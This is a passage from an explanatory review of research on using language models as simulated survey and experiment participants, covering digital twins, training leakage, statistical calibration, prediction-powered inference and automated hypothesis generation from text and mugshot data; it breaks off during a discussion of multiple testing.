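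Most of the successes in survey experiments concern stated attitudes and intentions, so extending them to behaviour would be risky, although the evidence on behaviour is not all negative. *The AI interviewer* reports that another group, Chen and colleagues, predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments in economics with about 78% accuracy. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often a simple rule, such as always predicting that the treatment works as intended, would have been right.

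### Simulating particular people

Some researchers address the lack of variation by building digital twins, simulated subjects that are each based on a real person. Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and put the transcripts into the prompts. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* reports that the twins matched participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, 85% as often as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the twins would match 68%.

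Toubia and colleagues built simulated twins of over 2,000 people from their answers to more than 500 questions, collected in four sessions. The twins predicted further answers with 72% accuracy, which is 88% of the accuracy with which people's own earlier answers predicted their later ones. But the twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in the same people. Predicting individuals well evidently doesn't guarantee good estimates of experimental effects. An effect is a difference between two averages, often small compared with the differences between people, so the twins can be close on most answers and still miss it.

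Later work also makes the individual predictions look less impressive. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the people in Toubia's sample back for 19 new preregistered studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies covered 164 outcomes, from sharing news articles to attitudes towards hiring algorithms. The main analysis used GPT-4.1.

| Information about the person in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
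|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None (GPT-4.1) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All 500-odd answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale. Random answers score 0.629, so 0.748 is only 0.119 better than random. Using the full set of answers instead of demographic traits alone improved accuracy by an insignificant 0.002, but it did improve the correlation, which reflects whether the twins put people in the right order. Suppose two people rate their stress at 2 and 4. Twins who answer 3 and 3 are off by one point each, and so are twins who answer 3 and 5, but only the second pair shows who is more stressed.

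Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and other models, and the best correlation from any version was 0.23. For the average outcome, the twins' mean answer differed from the human mean by about a third of a standard deviation. A survey of eight to ten randomly chosen people would have estimated the human mean about as accurately.

Other researchers change the model instead of the prompt. Binz and colleagues built Centaur by training an existing model on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. They say it can predict and simulate behaviour in "any experiment expressible in natural language". Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training better than existing psychological theories did, and they also tested it on experiments left out of the training. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social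 Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues used a similar approach with 2.9 million answers from 210 social science experiments. Their model's predicted answers matched the human distributions 36% better in studies it had not seen.

The claim about "any experiment" goes further than these tests. When Peng and colleagues built their digital twins on Centaur, the twins did worse than those built on GPT-4.1. This shows that success in one large family of experiments may not carry over to another. It doesn't show that training on human behaviour is a mistake, because Centaur was trained mostly on laboratory choices and started from an older model.

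Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026), in *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, found such failures in a simpler method, which converts the description of an experiment into numbers and uses regression to predict behaviour from them. The method's predictions looked accurate under standard checks but could be badly wrong in new conditions, sometimes reversing the true relationship, probably because it had picked up accidental patterns in the experiments it learned from. Researchers would need to test Centaur in conditions unlike those in its training to know how far this criticism applies to it.

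### How simulated people differ from real ones

Detailed descriptions make simulated people less alike, but they still vary less than real people. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins varied less than the people they represented on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins' answers were also closer to GPT-4.1's answers with no personal information than to the real people's answers, and closer still to the answers of twins based only on demographic traits. Although the prompt included the person's 500 answers, the model seems to have relied mostly on general associations with the person's sex, age, education and party.

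Models can caricature the groups they simulate. Hullman and colleagues describe research by Wang and colleagues, who asked models to answer as members of particular groups and compared the answers with those of real people. The simulated answers were often closer to what outsiders expected the group to say than to what its members said. Models were also less consistent when asked to play someone with an unexpected combination of traits, such as a conservative who welcomes immigration. A simulation of how a message affects different groups could therefore exaggerate the differences between groups and miss the disagreements within them.

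Simulations are less reliable on socially sensitive topics, where social scientists need to be most careful. In a study by Cui and colleagues, the share of main effects that the simulations reproduced fell from 77% to 42% for topics such as race and gender. One plausible reason is that developers train models to avoid prejudiced answers, which real participants sometimes give. Peng and colleagues found that simulations were also less accurate when one answer was clearly more respectable than another. Their digital twins also expressed more trust in other people than the real participants did, and more willingness to accept algorithms in hiring.

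Simulated people tend to know too much and reason too well. In Peng and colleagues' studies, they often answered factual questions perfectly and did not show two well-known inconsistencies in human choice. One is the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly worse version of a product makes the better version more popular. The other is the compromise effect, a preference for whichever option is in the middle. Psychologists and behavioural economists often study such mistakes, and they can't learn what causes them by experimenting on simulated people who don't make them.

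But the twins did make some human mistakes when the experiment was famous. People tend to stay with whichever option is preselected, which psychologists call the default effect. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic version of the experiment and none in a new version that Peng and colleagues tried. This is probably because GPT-4.1's training data described the classic experiment, so its answers reflected the published result instead of a general understanding of how people choose.

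Memorization can't explain all the successes. GPT-4's predictions in the survey experiments remained accurate for studies that had not been published or posted when its training data ended. This is the best evidence that a simulation can be informative about an experiment that isn't in the model's training data, at least if the experiment resembles familiar ones. Such tests are unusual, however. According to Hullman and colleagues, of the 53 comparisons of models with human participants in a review by Anthis and colleagues, only the one by Hewitt and colleagues both tested new scenarios and compared the model's predictions with human forecasts of the same results.

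Newer models are harder to test this way because their training data include more recent studies and some can search the web while they answer. Hewitt suggested to Miller that researchers may need an archive of unpublished studies that have never been online. The 15 experiments in the comparison by Ye and colleagues came from journals, so GPT-6 Sol and the other leading models may have been exposed to the results. If so, their large errors in effect size are even more striking, and their record of predicting the direction of effects is less impressive.

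### Errors in the human results

Human experiments are also an imperfect standard. Many have too few participants to reliably detect the effects they study, and the results of well-known psychology experiments often fail to replicate. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect will miss one in five. A simulation that reproduces 81% of published effects may therefore do about as well as a second human experiment. Hullman and colleagues point out that few comparisons take this into account, though Cui and colleagues compared their correlations, of roughly 0.5, with those between original human studies and human replications.

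Some apparent false positives may be real effects that small human studies missed because of noise. Suppose a simulation gives significant results for 81% of real effects and 83% of apparently absent ones, and a third of the apparently absent effects are in fact real. If the simulation also detects 81% of that third, it must give significant results for 84% of the truly absent effects to reach 83% overall. It would therefore be no better at telling real effects from absent ones after the human results were corrected.

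Noise also doesn't explain why the simulated effects are too large. Random error makes some human estimates too large and others too small, so it roughly cancels out over many experiments. Journals prefer significant results, which tends to inflate published effects, but simulated effects larger than the published ones would be even further from the truth. The survey experiments that Ashokkumar and colleagues collected averaged about 1,700 participants, enough to keep the noise fairly low, and GPT-4 still predicted effects about twice as large as those measured.

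## What would make simulated answers valid evidence about people?

To believe a new simulated result, a researcher needs more than a good record of past matches. She also needs grounds for thinking that the new case resembles the ones already checked and that the model's errors won't distort the quantity she wants to know. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, turn these two requirements into formal conditions. They treat the model as a black box that receives and returns text, so the conditions apply to any model.

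The conditions for validity depend on whether the researcher faces a prediction problem or an estimation problem. In a prediction problem, such as checking a simulator's track record, she wants to know how well a model forecasts an outcome, for example how often it correctly predicts which of two messages people will find more persuasive. In an estimation problem, she wants the value of a quantity, such as the effect of a seller's attachment on the chance of a deal, and uses the model's output in place of measurements that would be expensive to collect. A simulated experiment is an estimation problem because simulated answers replace human ones.

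### Training leakage

Prediction requires that there be no training leakage, meaning no overlap between the model's training text and the material the researcher tests it on. Suppose a model correctly predicts 95% of the results that appear in its training text and 65% of all others. If 80% of the experiments in a researcher's test appear in that text, she will measure an accuracy of 89%. If only 10% of the experiments she later simulates appear there, the model's accuracy across all of these later experiments will be 68%.

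Ludwig and colleagues looked for leakage in descriptions of 10,000 bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016. They gave GPT-4o the first half of each description and asked for the rest, and it completed 344 of them exactly. When they told it to ignore information from after a bill's introduction, it still completed 330. In a similar test on 10,000 financial headlines, a date restriction raised the number of exact completions from 60 to 73. Such instructions evidently don't remove leakage. The counts also understate it, since a text can improve a model's answers even if the model can't reproduce it word for word.

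They also report that GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a bill would pass the House 91.2% of the time, and attribute this to leakage. This is weaker evidence than the completions, because only 7.4% of the bills passed, so always predicting failure would have been right 92.6% of the time.

Their formal condition compares two probabilities for each text:

leakage term = P(in training text | researcher selected it) / P(in training text) − 1

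If this is zero for every text, the model's average error in the test is an unbiased estimate of its average error on the cases of interest. A researcher can meet this condition by using an open-weight model released before anyone ran the test experiments, by testing on results that have never been public, or by drawing test cases at random from a complete list of the cases of interest. Random selection works even if some of the listed cases were in the model's training data, because the sample then contains about the same share of those cases as the list.

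The first option usually means giving up the strongest models. Hullman and colleagues point out that developers of the large proprietary models that best imitate people typically disclose nothing about the training data except a cut-off date.

Leakage also makes it harder to judge a model's ideas. If a model suggests using people's distance from the nearest college to study how education affects earnings, it may be repeating a well-known published strategy. Ludwig and colleagues use this example to argue that researchers should test how well a model generates hypotheses in unfamiliar settings.

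### Small errors and wrong effects

A simulated experiment can give the wrong effect even if there is no leakage and the model's errors are small on average. The trouble arises when the errors vary with the cause under study. Let Z be 1 for people who saw a message and 0 for people who didn't, and let the error be a person's simulated answer minus the person's real answer. Hullman and colleagues show that a regression of the simulated answers on Z gives, in a large sample:

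estimated effect = true effect + Cov(Z, error) / Var(Z)

The last term has the same form as the bias that Gui and Toubia derived for unstated details in a prompt. Here the error includes any difference between a simulated answer and a human one, whatever its cause.

Suppose half the people saw the message, and the model's answers are on average 0.1 too high for those people and 0.1 too low for the rest. The average error is zero. But if Z is 1 for people who saw the message and 0 for the rest, Var(Z) is 0.25 and Cov(Z, error) is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the estimated effect is 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2 too high. If the true effect is 0.2, the simulation will estimate 0.4.

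If the model's answers were instead 0.5 too high for everyone, the covariance would be zero and the estimated effect would be correct, even though both group averages would be badly wrong. A simulated experiment can therefore estimate an effect correctly despite large errors, as long as the average error is the same in every condition. Perkowski, whose analysis Hullman and colleagues summarise, calls this requirement the treatment-invariant simulation assumption. Simulations that exaggerate effects violate it by definition, because their average error differs between conditions.

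A model can predict most individual answers correctly and still get the difference between groups wrong. Suppose 50% of one group and 60% of another would answer yes to a question, and a model correctly predicts the answers of 90% of the people in each group. If all its mistakes in the first group turn a no into a yes, and all its mistakes in the second turn a yes into a no, the simulated results will be 60% and 50%, reversing the difference.

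That case is extreme, but labels that are 90% accurate can also seriously distort results. In a computer simulation by Egami and colleagues that Hullman and colleagues describe, regression estimates based on such labels had a bias of roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. A confidence interval accounts for the noise from having a limited number of cases, but not for a model's systematic errors. Adding more labels of the same quality therefore makes the interval narrower without moving it towards the truth.

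Ludwig and colleagues prove that a model can safely replace human measurement for every possible question only if it reproduces that measurement exactly. For a single question, a limit on the size of the errors may be enough. If no group average is off by more than 0.1, the difference between two groups can't be off by more than 0.2, so a simulated difference of 1 would mean a real difference of at least 0.8. But the researcher would need human data to establish that limit.

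Yang (2026), in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data*, reaches a more optimistic conclusion, proving that a well-calibrated model can predict average responses as accurately as any method could. The proof assumes that the training data represent the population, and Yang excludes new kinds of experiment with no counterpart in those data, as well as research into the mechanisms of behaviour. Those exclusions cover much of what an automated search for hypotheses is meant to find. Yang's own formula also contains the bias that worries Ludwig and colleagues:

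expected squared error = variation among people + average squared bias

The model reaches the best possible accuracy only if its bias is zero in every condition. Squared error is also a poor guide to how well a model estimates effects. In the example with errors of 0.1, if people's answers have a variance of 1, the bias raises the expected squared error only from 1.00 to 1.01 but doubles the estimated effect.

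### Measuring and removing the errors

A researcher who can't assume that the errors are harmless can measure them. She runs the experiment on a random sample of people, the validation sample, and also has the model predict those same people's answers. She then has the model predict answers for many more people from the same population. This is statistical calibration, and its simplest form estimates the average answer in one condition as:

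corrected mean = mean of the N simulated answers + mean of (human answer − simulated answer) for the n people in the validation sample

Suppose 5,000 simulated answers in one condition average 4.6 on a seven-point scale. In the validation sample for that condition, the simulated answers average 4.5 and the human answers 4.1, so the researcher subtracts 0.4 from 4.6 to get a corrected mean of 4.2. She does the same for the other condition, then subtracts one corrected mean from the other to estimate the effect. Because she measures the gap separately in each condition, the correction removes the bias that arises when simulation error differs between conditions.

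The precision of a corrected mean depends on its variance:

variance = Var(simulated answer) / N + Var(human answer − simulated answer) / n

Simulated answers are easy to produce in large numbers, so she can make the first term very small. The second term depends on how closely the model's answers track differences between people. A model whose answers are always two points too high is just as useful here as one with no bias, because subtracting a constant doesn't change the variance of the gap.

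If the model tracks people badly, though, this version is worse than ignoring the model. Prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023 and later refined, avoids this by giving the simulated answers a weight, λ:

corrected mean = human mean + λ × (mean of the N simulated answers − mean simulated answer in the validation sample)

With λ = 1 this is the simple correction, and with λ = 0 it is the human mean alone. The weight that minimises the variance is:

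λ = N / (N + n) × Cov(human, simulated) / Var(simulated)

If the number of simulated answers, N, is very large and r is the correlation between people's real and simulated answers, the variance of the estimate with this weight is Var(human) × (1 − r²) / n. The n people in the validation sample then give as precise an estimate as n / (1 − r²) people would without a model. This is the best case, since a smaller N reduces the gain. The table shows how many people without a model would match a validation sample of 500. The last column assumes that simulated answers vary as much as human ones.

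| Correlation between human and simulated answers | Worth with the best weight | Worth with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 521 people | 313 people |
| 0.35 | 570 people | 385 people |
| 0.6 | 781 people | 625 people |
| 0.8 | 1,389 people | 1,250 people |

*The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) applies prediction-powered inference to social science experiments. It treats human answers as the gold standard and the model's predictions as observations that may or may not be informative. It also helps researchers decide how many people to recruit and how many predictions to buy.

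The gains so far have been small. According to Hullman and colleagues, when Broska and colleagues added 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas, the result was at most as precise as one from 11,275 human decisions alone. Krsteski and colleagues added predictions to 100 human responses from each of two large surveys and gained up to 14%. By the formula above, gains of this size correspond to a correlation of about 0.35.

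The formula uses the correlation between individual people's real and simulated answers within a condition. For Peng and colleagues' digital twins, that correlation averaged only 0.20, and at that level adding simulated answers to a sample of 500 people gives the precision of 521 people. Using the 0.85 correlation between real and simulated treatment effects in the survey experiments that Hewitt and colleagues collected would wrongly suggest a much larger gain.

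*Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) gives an example in which a researcher has $5,000, a human response costs $5, and a prediction costs one cent. The software recommends 970 people and 7,500 simulated ones, with two predictions for each. The expected standard error is 0.043, compared with 0.060 if the whole budget went to 1,000 people. Matching that precision with people alone would take about 1,900 of them. But the data are invented, and the predictions were constructed to correlate with the true answers at about 0.77 in one condition and 0.64 in the other. If the correlation were 0.2, adding predictions to the 970 people would give at most the precision of about 1,010 people.

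Calibration works better when the text largely determines the right answer. Ludwig and colleagues tested it on the policy topics of congressional bills, which trained annotators had already labelled. They repeatedly drew 5,000 bills, used the human labels for only 250 of them, and estimated how a bill's topic was related to facts about its sponsor. Across many models and prompts, the uncorrected estimates were often badly biased, while the corrected ones were close to unbiased and their confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. The corrected estimates were also more precise than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. (Their printed formula adds the estimated bias to the regression coefficient, but the bias should be subtracted, as their text says.) A person's background reveals much less about how they will answer a question than a bill's description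 usually reveals about its topic.

All these methods require a validation sample that comes from the same population as the simulated cases, or that the researcher knows how to reweight to match it. The model must not have trained on the validation answers. For the same reason, a researcher who uses some people's answers to improve her prompt should use other people's answers to correct the results.

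An unbiased method is also right only on average over many possible samples, so its estimate from any single sample can still be misleading. In another of van Loon and Kanopka's examples, the true effect was 0.3. The human data alone gave an estimate of 0.50, and the most flexible calibrated method gave 0.18. Both confidence intervals contained the true effect, but the calibrated one also contained zero.

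Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher who has recruited enough people to measure the model's errors would be equally satisfied with the human answers alone. At current correlations, she often would be. A 13% gain matters more in a large health trial, where it could save the cost of recruiting hundreds of people, than in a survey experiment with 200 volunteers.

### Exploration and confirmation

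Calibration is one of three strategies that Hullman and colleagues distinguish for using simulated people. Many researchers instead validate a model first, by showing that it reproduces human results on some tasks, and then rely on it to simulate people on related tasks where they have no human data. Some generalise only to small variations, such as a game with more rounds. Others go much further, claiming for example that Centaur can simulate any experiment that someone can describe in words.

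This strategy assumes, without testing, that the model's errors on the new task will be as harmless as those on the old ones. But a model can be accurate on one task and fail on a closely related one. Ludwig and colleagues cite many examples, including a model that could reliably calculate (9/5)x + 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but not (7/5)x + 31. A person who could do the first could do the second, so experience with people is a poor guide to how far a model's success will extend. Hullman likewise concludes in a blog post, *Validating language models as study participants* (2025), that replicating human behaviour on some tasks isn't sufficient evidence that a model will do so on related ones.

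The remaining strategy is for a researcher to simulate many possible experiments and then validate the most promising ones by running them on people. Errors in the simulation can lead her to waste money on bad ideas or drop good ones, but they can't produce a false conclusion by themselves, because she bases her conclusion on the human experiment. Her p-value also keeps its usual meaning if she fixed the analysis beforehand, since the simulation didn't use the participants' answers.

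How much this saves depends on how well the simulation separates true hypotheses from false ones. Suppose 10 of 100 candidate hypotheses are true, and the simulation has the error rates estimated earlier for the best ordinary model in Ye and colleagues' comparison. About 9 of the true hypotheses and 65 of the false ones would give significant simulated results, leaving about 74 to test on people. Ranking the hypotheses by simulated effect size and testing the top few should work better, though Hullman and colleagues warn that such rankings are coarser than they look, especially when the true effects are small. They suggest that laboratories publish their simulated rankings alongside the human results so others can learn how coarse the rankings are in each field.

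Hullman and colleagues consider the two strategies without statistical correction useful for many exploratory tasks but unsuitable for confirmatory research, where a researcher needs to know how often her method would give a wrong answer. Calibration can provide that, under assumptions she can state and partly check. Their view seems right for a study of one particular effect. But a researcher can obtain a guarantee about cases without human participants if she accepts a guarantee about their average.

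### Testing a simulator on a defined family of games

Manning and Horton make the strongest case for going beyond experiments people have already completed. They began with a game in which two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Someone who doesn't think about the other player might request 20. Someone who expects that would request 19, someone who expects 19 would request 18, and so on. Economists call the number of these steps a player's level of reasoning.

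In the original experiment, 62% of 108 students requested 17 or 18 shekels. GPT-4o, without further instructions, requested 19 in 87% of 1,000 attempts. Manning and Horton then wrote ten prompts, most of them describing players with different levels of reasoning, and found the mixture of these prompts that best matched the students' requests. Almost half the weight went to a prompt describing a player who varies between one, two and three steps of reasoning.

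They tested this mixture on two variants of the game with different payoffs, without adjusting the weights. Its distance from the human answers, on a standard measure of the difference between distributions, was 84% smaller than unmodified GPT-4o's in one variant and 71% smaller in the other. They also tried prompts with no basis in theory. A mixture of players told to always pick a particular number matched the original game perfectly but did worse than unmodified GPT-4o on both variants. The best mixture of historical figures was 89% Julius Caesar and fitted even the original game poorly.

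The variants guard against a prompt that merely reproduces one data set, but they don't justify a statistical claim about other games. To support such a claim, Manning and Horton drew 1,500 games at random from their family of 883,320. The games varied in the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the rules for winning it, with players cooperating in some games and competing in others. Each of 4,500 recruits played one game. After exclusions, 4,249 people and 1,490 games remained. The simulated players had been fixed months before the family of games existed.

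For each game, Manning and Horton compared the probabilities that two methods gave to the choices people actually made:

score = average of [log P(choice | simulated players) − log P(choice | rival method)]

On average, the simulated players gave people's choices 1.54 times as much probability as unmodified GPT-4o did. The ratio was 1.48 against a leading model of how people with different levels of reasoning play, and 1.38 against the game-theoretic equilibrium. It was only 1.22 against treating every permitted number as equally likely, a modest improvement over random guessing. The simulated players' most likely choice matched the human choice 24% of the time, in games with 6 to 21 options.

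Because the games were a random sample, their average score is an unbiased estimate of the average over the whole family, including games that nobody played, and the confidence interval applies to that average. A small sampling mistake made some types of game slightly more likely to be drawn, but the results were similar across types. The guarantee also requires random assignment of people to games, independent answers, and methods that never give zero probability to something people do. It holds even if the games don't resemble one another and some were in the model's training data, since those games would appear in the sample about as often as in the family.

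About three people per game were enough because the uncertainty depends mainly on the number of games:

variance of the average score = (variance of the true score between games + average sampling noise within a game) / number of games

More people per game would reduce only the second part, while more games would reduce both. This favours many small experiments over a few large ones when validating a simulator.

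The guarantee covers the average score, so the simulated players can still be wrong about any particular game. They predicted people's choices better than unmodified GPT-4o in 71.5% of the games, though noise from having so few people per game probably makes that figure too low. The guarantee is also only a comparison between methods, so the better method may still not be accurate enough for a given purpose. It applies to one version of GPT-4o with one set of prompts, predicting people recruited through Prolific, and a different model would need a new test.

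The results also provide no statistical assurance about the mug sale, because it isn't one of the 883,320 games in the family. Manning and Horton acknowledge that using a prompt in a new environment involves "an unavoidable inductive leap", but argue that basing the prompt on theory at least makes the leap easier to assess. A researcher can ask whether levels of reasoning matter in the new setting, but she couldn't sensibly ask the same about Julius Caesar.

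Even within the family, better predictions of choices don't guarantee better estimates of effects. To test how well the simulated players predict the effect of a larger bonus, Manning and Horton would need to sample pairs of games that differ only in the bonus, have people play both versions, and compare the human effects with the simulated ones. Their method allows this. A research system could define a family of experiments in advance, run a random sample of them on people, and report how often the simulation got the direction of the effect right. If it was right 95% of the time, a simulated result for another experiment drawn at random from the family would be strong evidence of that effect's direction, though not a measurement of the effect.

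### Simulation without human data

A system that has no human data can't make either kind of correction. What it observes is:

simulated effect = human effect + difference in average error between conditions

In the simulated mug sale, the chance of a deal fell by 2.5 points with each step up in the seller's attachment to the mug. This would happen if attachment had the same effect on people and the model's errors were the same at every level of attachment. It would also happen if each step raised the chance of a deal among people by 2 points, as GPT-4 predicted when asked directly, and the model's errors lowered it by 4.5 points with each step.

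Such a system can still rank hypotheses, and its ranking deserves some weight if similar simulations have ranked human effects well. It can't confirm that a hypothesis is true of people, however small its p-values. Confirmation requires either testing the hypothesis on people or showing that it belongs to a validated family. Systems such as auto-psych, which recruit and pay their own participants, could run the human test without a researcher's help.

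## How are hypotheses drawn from real data, and how are they tested?

Researchers need human data to confirm a simulated result, so some builders of automated systems start from human data rather than simulations. Their systems search court files, headlines or online arguments for patterns and turn these into hypotheses. An algorithm can take in far more detail than a person can, but it stores what it learns as millions of numbers. A person or a language model has to put the pattern into words before anyone can test it in another setting.

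### Mugshots and judges

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, developed a procedure for drawing hypotheses from data while studying which defendants judges jail before trial. By law, this decision should depend on the risk the defendant poses. They trained an algorithm to predict judges' decisions and found that the pixels of the mugshot alone accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation. Detention rates differed by 20.4 percentage points between the quarters of defendants with the highest and lowest predictions from the mugshot, compared with only 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes. Because the algorithm predicts what judges do, its predictions are not evidence about which defendants are dangerous.

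Age, sex, race, skin colour and the facial traits that psychologists had already studied, such as attractiveness and trustworthiness, together explained only 22.3% of the variation in the algorithm's predictions. This suggests that the algorithm did not simply rediscover known biases. Ludwig and Mullainathan also paid people to guess from mugshots whom the judge would detain. People did slightly better than chance, and the algorithm remained highly predictive after the researchers accounted for these guesses.

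To find out what the algorithm responded to, they altered mugshots to raise or lower the predicted chance of detention as far as possible. This gave them pairs of artificial faces that differed in little else. Two real mugshots with different predictions would also have differed in many irrelevant ways.

People recruited online then guessed which face in each pair had the higher predicted chance of detention, and received feedback on their guesses. Their accuracy rose from slightly above 50% to nearly 70%. When they described the difference in their own words, many named the same feature. A separate group rated real mugshots for that feature, and the ratings correlated with the algorithm's predictions. Ludwig and Mullainathan then made new pairs that did not differ in the first feature, and people named a second one.

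The two features were being well-groomed and being "heavy-faced", which means having a wide, round or puffy face. Judges were more likely to release defendants with either feature. They detained roughly 23% of defendants overall, but the rate was 5.5 percentage points lower for the most well-groomed quarter than for the least, and 7 points lower for the most heavy-faced quarter than for the least. Both patterns were new to staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society.

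Ludwig and Mullainathan had outsiders name the features because researchers who study such pairs may see what they expect, as people do in an inkblot test. Another team can also repeat the procedure with new participants and check whether they name the same features.

### Having a language model name the pattern

Language models greatly reduce the work of the naming step, at least for text. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) describes the usual approach. A program samples a few texts from each of two groups, such as headlines with many clicks and headlines with few, and prompts a language model to propose differences between them. It then keeps the proposals that best distinguish the groups. Some systems repeat this with the examples that their current hypotheses misclassify.

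In *Words That Work*, Batista and Ross (2024) combined language models with machine learning and psychology experiments to find out which wording attracts readers. They started with more than 60,000 headlines from over 32,000 A/B tests, in which a website shows different versions to visitors at random and compares the responses. They then tested some of the resulting hypotheses on data from another 1,600 A/B tests and more than 5,000 social media posts. Describing physical reactions increased engagement, while focusing on positive aspects of human behaviour reduced it. Mentioning multimedia, such as GIFs and videos, increased engagement in one of these two data sets and reduced it in the other, a reversal that neither data set alone would have revealed.

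Even data from randomised tests can be faulty. In June 2024, the team behind the Upworthy Research Archive, a public collection of headline tests from 2013 to 2015, reported systematic problems with the randomisation in 22% of the tests. Unless researchers remove the affected tests, an automated search could produce hypotheses about wording from differences that were caused by faulty randomisation.

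### Sparse autoencoders

A prompt usually contains only a small sample of texts, so a language model may miss a pattern or overrate one that happens to be common in the sample. In 2025 Movva and colleagues introduced HypotheSAEs, a method that searches all the texts before a language model describes anything. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that separates the concepts in a text.

An existing model first converts each text into a list of numbers, x, which represents its meaning. These numbers are hard to interpret individually because each tends to mix many concepts. The sparse autoencoder converts x into another list, z, in which nearly all the entries are zero, and then tries to reconstruct x from z. In one common version, training minimises:

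loss = Σ (x − reconstruction)² + λ × Σ |z|

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises non-zero entries, so a larger λ leaves fewer of them. Each headline involves only a few of the concepts that headlines can mention, so each entry tends to represent one recognisable concept. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from news headlines, including an entry for protests and another for cats.

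A regression then selects the entries that best predict the outcome, such as the number of clicks. For each selected entry, a language model compares texts where the entry is strongly active with texts where it is zero, and describes the difference. Researchers can check the description by having a language model label other texts for the described concept and seeing whether the labels match the entry's values. If they don't, the description has missed whatever predicts the outcome.

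Sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler methods in two large evaluations of how well they detect concepts that researchers had specified in advance, and a team at Google DeepMind gave them lower priority as a result. Peng, Movva and colleagues reply that someone looking for a hypothesis doesn't yet know which concept to specify, so the simpler methods can't help. This is a good defence of using sparse autoencoders to propose hypotheses. But judging by the evaluations, once a concept has been named, one of the simpler methods would probably measure it better.

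Selecting the patterns that best predict an outcome also tends to pick up confounded ones. For example, mentions of national parks help predict which US party a speaker belongs to because public land is unevenly spread across the states, although parks are not an inherently partisan issue. Xu, Liu and Ai have the researcher list such background variables, and their method looks for differences among texts that share the same values of them. On artificial data in which the relevant texts were rare, the method scored 0.53 on a scale where 1 means perfect recovery of the known differences, compared with 0.23 for ordinary selection. A separate version handles patterns that reverse from one group to another. Both versions depend on the researcher knowing which variables to list.

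### A proposer and a tester

ExperiGen, built by Sengupta and colleagues, has its agents, a proposer and a tester, look for confounders themselves. The proposer receives a summary of the data, a few example texts and the hypotheses accepted so far, and might suggest that counterarguments with citations are more likely to change someone's mind. The tester decides what to measure, has a language model label each text for citations, writes and runs the statistical code, and reports the p-value and effect size. The proposer then revises the hypothesis, for example by asking the tester to control for the length of the argument. The system accepts a version only if its p-value is below the usual threshold divided by the number of rounds (a Bonferroni correction). With four rounds, the threshold drops from 0.05 to 0.0125.

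An example from the US Congress best shows the value of these rounds. HypotheSAEs had found that speakers who say "I ask unanimous consent" are likely to be Republicans. ExperiGen found the same correlation, but the proposer then prompted the tester to control for the session. The correlation disappeared, and it reversed in sessions with a Democratic majority. Members of the majority party use the phrase more, and 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority.

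ExperiGen finds two to four times as many significant hypotheses as earlier methods, partly because of this kind of revision. In one comparison, it found 18 significant hypotheses about news headlines and 16 about fake reviews, but at most 8 and 7 without the later rounds. It can also test relationships between texts, which the earlier methods can't. For example, on a forum where people invite others to change their minds, early replies succeeded 19.9% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the rest.

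Data scientists rejected fewer than 5% of the hypotheses that ExperiGen had accepted, compared with 20–25% of those accepted by earlier methods. The tester is less reliable than this low rejection rate suggests. Sengupta and colleagues gave it 20 hypotheses from published studies, and with the default model it correctly validated 70% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. With o3, a stronger model, it correctly validated 90% and 70%.

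Sengupta and colleagues also tested one hypothesis on a company's website. The hypothesis, which ExperiGen generated from existing data, was that sign-up forms do better if they are horizontally centred and have a soft shadow. A Fortune 500 consumer brand randomly split a page's traffic evenly between the existing version and a redesign based on the hypothesis. The redesign produced 15,100 sign-ups and the existing version 3,400, an increase of 344% with a p-value below one in a million. They report no visitor numbers with this result, so the share of visitors who signed up is unknown. But because the traffic was split evenly, the ratio of sign-ups, about 4.4, is a reasonable estimate of the effect, and it is close to the 3.8 that ExperiGen had predicted.

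This is strong evidence that the redesign worked on that page. It supports the hypothesis less directly, because a single comparison can't separate the effects of centring, the shadow and any other changes. The size of the increase also depends on how bad the old form was. The test didn't include a version by a professional designer, so it doesn't show that the system's idea was better than what a person would have tried.

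### Testing a thousand hypotheses

An agent can test thousands of hypotheses, most of which may be false. Suppose it tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 50 are true, with a significance threshold of 5% and a power of 80%, meaning that each true effect has an 80% chance of passing. On average, 40 true hypotheses and about 48 of the 950 false ones pass, so more than half of the apparent discoveries are false. If the agent retests all 88 on fresh data, about 32 true and 2 false ones remain.

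| Procedure | True hypotheses that pass (of 50) | False hypotheses that pass (of 950) |
|---|---|---|
| One test on all the data | 40 | 48 |
| A second test on an equal amount of fresh data | 32 | 2 |
| Data split in half, with one test on each half | 13 | 2 |
| One test on all the data, Bonferroni correction | 5 | fewer than 1 |

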